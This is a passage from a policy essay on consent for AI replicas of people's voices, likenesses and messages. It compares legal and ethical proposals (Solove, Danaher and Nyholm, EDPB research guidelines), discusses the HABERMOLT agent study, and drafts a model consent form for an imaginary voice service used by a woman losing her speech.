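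This argument is much weaker for consumer services. Fine-tuning a voice takes little computing, so a company loses hardly any investment when it deletes one user's replica. It may lose a subscriber, but that happens routinely. It also usually hasn't paid the user anything that it could reclaim.

For paid replicas, a fixed term is the simplest compromise. The company knows how long it has to earn back its costs, and the person doesn't have to give a reason for leaving when the term ends. The contract should require the company to delete the model at that point. Otherwise the company would keep a working replica, and only the contract would prevent its use. But a fixed term doesn't help someone who finds out in the first month that their replica is being used to sell quack medicine.

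Another compromise is to let the person stop new uses at any time while finished works remain available. The podcaster's company would shut down the chatbot and delete her voice model, but it could leave the published episodes online. If it had paid her for three years in advance, she might refund the fee for the remaining time. The contract would have to define "new use". Otherwise, a company could run an old advertisement for years, or translate a finished video into twenty languages and call it the same work.

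Leaving finished works alone would still be unfair to actors like Simon Lee, who couldn't get the videos of his replica removed. The law could make an exception for works that seriously mislead the public or misrepresent the person, and an independent body could decide disputes. Studios would then have little reason to fear losing an ordinary film, and Lee could at least have asked someone other than the company to remove the slimming tea ad.

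## When is consent enough, and how could it be asked for better?

Because a company can't always undo a replica when someone withdraws consent, a lot depends on the original agreement. Some people think adults should be free to license themselves on any terms they like. Others think consent is the right test but companies ask for it badly. A third group wants limits that apply whatever a person has signed. People have the same argument about consent in much of the law. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) find that American law has come to rely more on consent, while doubts about whether it works have grown.

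### Leaving the choice to adults

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". Consent can likewise make an AI copy of someone's voice a useful tool rather than a theft.

Imagine a woman with motor neurone disease who will probably lose her speech within a year. She wants a company to copy her voice now, so that a tablet can later speak the words she types. She knows the company might go bankrupt or lose her data, but she still badly wants the voice. She has to make the recordings while she can still speak, so a law that made her wait for an ethics panel would protect her from a modest risk but could leave her without the voice.

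Lange and Nyholm's *Beyond Deepfakes* lists proposed uses for other replicas, including education, grief support, medical decisions and continuing a person's creative projects. People also don't need a worthy reason to consent. Solove, who criticizes current consent practice, accepts that some people gladly trade their data for discounts, and that respecting autonomy means allowing some choices that aren't in a person's interest. An actor who wants $1,000 for half a day's work could reasonably resent a regulator who stopped him from taking it.

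This is a good argument for letting people consent, but it doesn't justify how companies often get consent. Anyone who respects the woman's decision has no reason to count agreement to an unread clause as a decision. If every voice service also requires her to let it use her recordings to train other products, banning that requirement gives her more choice.

The argument also works best for risks that people take on themselves. When an avatar dressed as a surgeon recommends slimming tea, the actor it was made from agreed to something, but the viewers didn't. Friends whose messages end up in a chatbot didn't agree either. A perpetual licence also binds the signer's future self, whose freedom in twenty years matters too.

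### Asking under better conditions

Richards and Hartzog argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* that consent is most valid when people are rarely asked for it, can easily imagine the possible harm, and have an incentive to take the choice seriously. They call consent pathological when it is unwitting, coerced or incapacitated. For example, consent is unwitting if the person didn't notice the clause, coerced if they agreed because their job was threatened, and incapacitated if they are a child who can't weigh the risks.

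Requests to build replicas vary a lot by these standards:

| Request | Infrequent? | Is the harm easy to imagine? | Is there an incentive to choose carefully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the voice of someone losing speech | Yes | Mostly, since many people have heard of voice scams | Yes, she will rely on the result every day |
| Use selfies for a free picture feature | No, apps ask for similar things all the time | Hardly | Very little |
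| Build a chatbot from old messages | Yes | No, few people know what a model can infer | Some, if other people will talk to it |
| Record staff for a company avatar | Yes | Partly | Yes, but refusing may cost them their job |

Most requests for consent to a replica work better than cookie banners because hardly anyone makes a replica every day. People who ignore frequent pop-ups might still pay attention to a request to copy their voice. Meaningful consent is harder to get for behavioural data because the harm is abstract. A company could make the harm more concrete by analysing a small sample of someone's messages on their own device and showing them what it guessed about their health or politics.

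*Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (Frischmann and Rajtmajer, 2026) argues that the law should require "demonstrably informed consent". The company would have to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the important terms. The paper points out that companies already test comprehension in online ethics training, so the cost isn't prohibitive.

This would give companies a strong reason to explain their terms well. But when Ma and colleagues tested such quizzes on parents, only 54% passed even with the best design. A strict rule would have turned away nearly half of them, and it could also turn away the woman who needs a voice. More attempts and better explanations would help, although a company could also make the questions too easy. A quiz also can't fix a bad deal or help someone who has no real choice.

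### Limits that a signature doesn't remove

Solove doubts that better requests can solve the problem. He argues that most consent to data use is a fiction, and that stricter procedures can make things worse because a documented "yes" emboldens companies to do more with the data. A company with a video of someone agreeing to an avatar might well feel entitled to use the avatar more freely than a company that had only inferred consent from its terms.

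He doesn't want to abolish consent, because the government would then have to decide how people may share their data in countless situations. Instead, the law should treat most consent as "murky", meaning that it gives the company only a weak licence. The company would owe the person four duties:

- **Asking appropriately.** The method has to suit the risk, and the company can't use trickery.
- **Reasonable expectations.** Consent doesn't cover a use that people wouldn't reasonably expect, even if the company disclosed it.
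- **Loyalty.** The company must put the person's interests before its own.
- **Unreasonable risk.** Consent is invalid if the use creates an unreasonable risk of harm to the person or to society.

Under the second duty, a company couldn't start training AI on people's data just by adding a sentence to its privacy notice. The fourth duty would help the viewers of the tea advertisement, who have no contract to rely on. Solove compares these duties with the regulation of cars and medicines. People can choose a motorcycle, which is riskier than a car, but it still has to meet safety standards.

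Solove's proposal has its own problems. He wants companies to feel as if they are "walking a minefield" when they use data under murky consent. A large company can hire lawyers to guide it, but a small one that restores voices might give up. It is also hard to know what people reasonably expect from a product that most of them have never used. And when a business rents an actor's avatar, the platform would owe loyalty to the actor but be paid by the business.

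Solove's argument about scale is weaker for replicas than for ordinary data. He argues that strict consent can't work when thousands of organisations ask for it, but few people will license more than a handful of replicas. He accepts that clear consent is possible in some circumstances, and deliberately copying one's own voice for one's own use seems likely to be one of them.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a test for replicas in particular. Their "minimally viable permissibility principle" of 2024 holds that creating and using a digital duplicate, their term for a replica, is permissible if it meets five conditions:

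1. The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It produces at least some positive value.
3. People who interact with it know that it is a duplicate.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
5. The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

Under the consent condition, people must know who is copying them and why, and they should be able to try the duplicate and veto it before anyone else uses it. They can withdraw consent later, and the builder has to ask again before changing the duplicate's form or use.

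Even full consent doesn't settle the other four conditions. A busy husband might license a replica to listen to his wife talk about her day, but it would fail the last condition because she wants his attention and not just a listener. The tea advertisement fails the third condition if viewers think they are watching a real surgeon. Danaher and Nyholm expect risk reduction to be the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to control.

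The five conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. A replica that meets them all is permissible, though it may still be a bad idea, and one that fails a condition may be defensible in some contexts. This makes the principle more useful for approving replicas than for banning them. It also doesn't give anyone a remedy, which is why Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes combining it with enforceable legal rights.

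How much these limits matter depends on who controls what the replica says. A person's consent settles most of the questions when her replica voice speaks only the words she types, but far fewer when any customer can write a script for an actor's avatar.

### Permission for data and permission for output

Many contracts treat permission to use someone's recordings as permission to speak as that person. But someone could let a linguist study her recordings and still refuse to let anyone clone her voice. An instant clone needs only a few seconds of audio, so permission to use that audio matters much less than permission to generate speech.

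People can't foresee everything a model may produce from their data. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that consent also weakens over time, which they call "consent decay". Companies retrain their models, and the output of one may become training data for the next, so the latest output is less closely connected to the original consent.

They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which a free choice today reduces a person's choices later. Suppose an employee lets her company build a twin of her to answer routine questions. Her manager then asks the twin for the smallest pay rise she would accept, and offers her that. She agreed to the twin freely, but it has weakened her position in a negotiation she hadn't thought about.

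Consent to unseen output may still be possible. People give open-ended authority to lawyers and agents, and we accept this partly because those representatives owe them legal duties. Most replica companies owe no comparable duties. Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) suggests "data fiduciaries", go-betweens that would look after people's data and be legally bound to put those people first. It also recommends collective bargaining, so that people don't have to negotiate alone.

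Open-ended permission is easier to defend if the contract limits the uses or someone has a duty to protect the person being replicated. Many standard terms neither limit the uses nor create such a duty.

### How researchers ask

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem, because a hospital may collect a blood sample years before anyone knows which studies will use it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) describe two solutions. The board adopted the guidelines as a draft in April, and the public could comment until 25 June, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

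With broad consent, people agree to an area of research, such as cancer medicine, before the individual projects exist. Describing the area only as "scientific research" is too vague. Since people know less about the purpose, researchers have to offer other protection. They should publish details of each project, let participants subscribe to updates, and consider safeguards such as a time limit or an independent oversight body, which may include a representative of the participants.

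With dynamic consent, researchers ask again for each new project or stage once they know its purpose. The EDPB thinks this often suits long studies in which researchers and participants are in regular contact.

Researchers can also combine the two. In one of the EDPB's examples, a network of university hospitals asks patients for broad consent covering several medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews every project, and the network asks patients again if it adds a discipline. The hospitals can add new treatment data for five years. After that, they need to ask again at the patient's next visit, although researchers may keep using the older data for a specified period.

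In its guidelines, the EDPB distinguishes between consent to take part in a study and consent to the use of personal data. A company could likewise ask separately for permission to use someone's recordings and permission to speak as them. The EDPB also says that compensation for lost earnings normally leaves consent free, but that a payment that forms a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to affect it. By that standard, a fee of 4,600 euros might make consent less free for an actor who is sleeping on a friend's sofa.

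Park and colleagues, who interviewed more than 1,000 Americans, dealt with unforeseen uses mainly by restricting access. When they first published their study in 2024, they planned to let other researchers see combined answers to fixed questions. Anyone who wanted to ask individual agents new questions would have to go through a review. Unlike a consent form written in advance, a reviewer can reject a study that participants would have hated.

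The participants knew they were contributing to research, but the researchers later used the same interviews with a model that didn't exist in 2024. Broad consent to research on simulating people's attitudes would plausibly cover this reuse. Under dynamic consent, the researchers might have to ask participants again if the better model could reveal much more about them.

Companies can't simply copy the research rules. Private research can qualify for the legal exceptions only if it is genuinely scientific, which the EDPB assesses using six factors, so calling a commercial avatar "research" wouldn't be enough. Research also normally uses data without people's names where possible, whereas a replica is supposed to represent one identifiable person. Companies could still adopt research practices, such as independent review and asking for consent again for each new purpose, without claiming the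 exceptions.

### Five designs and what they cost

Each of these designs would improve on a single "accept" button, but none is free:

| Design | Cost to the person | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choices for building, training and sharing | A few more decisions | Less training data, because many people will say no |
| A preview before the final agreement | Time to try the replica | Building some replicas that people then reject |
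| Approval of each new use | Interruptions, and perhaps lost work | Slower sales and impatient customers |
| Expiry and renewal | Having to renew, or losing the replica | Reminders, lost licences and deletion |
| A right to inspect and correct | Checking for as long as the replica runs | Logs, editing tools and staff to handle complaints |

How well separate choices work depends heavily on the defaults. In the cookie experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, people almost never chose individual purposes, so a long menu that starts with everything switched on would mostly produce more consent for the company. If optional uses start switched off, people who ignore the menu are protected. Bonagiri and colleagues would also require separate consent for a replica's different powers. For example, a twin that drafts its owner's emails should need new authorisation before it can accept contracts for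 her.

A preview lets people hear the voice or argue with the chatbot before they commit, which better wording can't do. They should be able to type what a hostile stranger might, as well as try the company's cheerful examples. The company has to build the replica first, so it needs limited consent for the trial and must delete everything if the person refuses. A trial voice can be quick to build, since Alania-2 needs only about two minutes of computing to fine-tune one. A preview shows only how the current model behaves, so the person should get a new preview when the company replaces that model.

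Requiring approval for each use of a replica gives actors back the chance to turn down a script, but a person can't approve every reply from a chatbot that answers hundreds of questions. It makes more sense for people to approve types of use in advance and give individual approval only for things like advertisements, political messages and contracts.

According to Solove, an American law required companies to get separate consent before disclosing each video a customer had watched. Netflix wanted to make sharing on social media easier, so it lobbied Congress, which then allowed one consent to cover every video for up to two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran warned that people would end up disclosing videos they would rather have kept private. But when people are asked for consent often, they stop thinking about the requests.

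*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real use. It describes a public website of the same name where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, saves what it learns as a text file and can then join debates while the user is away. Users can also ask it to interview them about a specific topic first.

Opinions that HABERMOLT's agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on a new interview about the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 (1 is the highest possible). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without a new interview began with the same phrase. This suggests that the opinions sometimes reflected the model's habits instead of the users' views, although similarity is only a rough sign of misrepresentation because people may really agree. Giving an agent a longer profile didn't make its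 opinions more distinctive. Asking about the topic seemed to help, but the comparison included only 33 opinions based on such an interview, against 766 written without one.

Users could also edit or withdraw anything their agent had written. A weekly email showed them the action that seemed most likely to misrepresent them, with a link to correct it. But only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion revised one.

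Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, and people would probably check more carefully if a replica were speaking to their customers. But a company can't treat an unused "edit" button as proof that its replicas are accurate. Low and colleagues also found that a correction usually updated the agent's profile for future debates but didn't change similar opinions it had already submitted, so the more an agent had done, the more its user would have to correct by hand. A replica company should keep a record of what each replica says and check risky statements before they go out.

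Expiry protects people who have stopped paying attention, because permission eventually ends unless they renew it. This works well for advertising and training, but it would be cruel to the woman who has lost her speech, because missing an email could cut off her replica voice. When someone depends on a replica, the optional permissions should expire, but the basic service should continue until that person stops it.

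### One clause, rewritten

Suppose the woman with motor neurone disease finds a service that can copy her voice and also suggest sentences in her style, based on her old messages. She is seriously ill, but this doesn't make her consent invalid. Under the EDPB's research guidelines, being a patient doesn't in itself affect someone's capacity to consent freely, unless the illness severely affects them mentally or physically. The service's terms contain this clause, which I have made up from typical wording:

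> You grant the Company a perpetual, irrevocable, sub-licensable licence to use your content, including your voice, likeness and communications, to provide, develop and improve its services.

A better request, from an imaginary company called Lark Voice, might look like this:

> Lark Voice Ltd would like to make a copy of your voice and a tool that suggests sentences in your style. You can try both privately for two weeks. We will then ask whether you want to keep them. If you say no, we will delete them and our copies of your recordings and messages within 30 days. You keep your originals.
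>
> Please answer each question. Every answer is set to "no" until you change it.
>
> 1. **Voice.** I consent to Lark Voice using my recordings to make a copy of my voice. It will speak only sentences that I type or select.
> 2. **Suggestions.** I consent to Lark Voice using messages I wrote and have chosen, including what they reveal about my health, beliefs and relationships, to suggest sentences to me. It will not send or speak a suggestion unless I select it.
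> 3. **Training.** I consent to Lark Voice using my recordings to improve voices for other people. If I change my mind, Lark Voice will stop, but it may not be able to remove what its models have already learned.
>
> You can say yes to the voice and no to the rest, at the same price. We will not use your voice in advertising or let anyone else use it. Our hosting company stores the files and may not use them for anything else.
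>
> Your answers to questions 2 and 3 expire after a year unless you renew them. Your voice will keep working until you turn it off. On this page, you can change any answer and see or remove the messages the tool uses. We will ask you before we add a new use. If we replace the model, you can try the new version first and keep the old one for at least six months.

Before she can submit the form, she answers a few questions about it, such as who can use the voice and what happens if she later withdraws from training. If she gets one wrong, the service explains the correct answer and lets her try again, with a friend's help if she likes. The voice tells new listeners that it is artificial, and the company has an outside body review any new use before asking for her consent.

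This process meets the consent requirements of the stricter proposals fairly well. Lark Voice gives her separate choices and a preview, tests her understanding, and asks her again when something important changes. Its promises about advertising and other users also put her interests first, as a duty of loyalty would require. She can refuse training without losing the voice, and Lark Voice can't justify a bad use by pointing to a broad licence.

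This would be expensive for Lark Voice. Most customers would probably refuse training, some would reject the replica after the trial, and the company would have to run old and new models side by side. It might have to raise its prices, which would hurt customers who can't afford to pay more. A health service or a charity could reasonably pay the difference for people who need the voice to communicate.

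She still can't learn from the form what the tool will suggest or how using it will feel. As her illness progresses, typing may become exhausting, and she may start selecting suggestions that are close enough to what she meant. She would be approving every sentence, as described in the form, but the suggestions would gradually determine more of what she said. Her family might notice that she sounded unusually agreeable and not know whether she had changed or was too tired to correct the suggestions.
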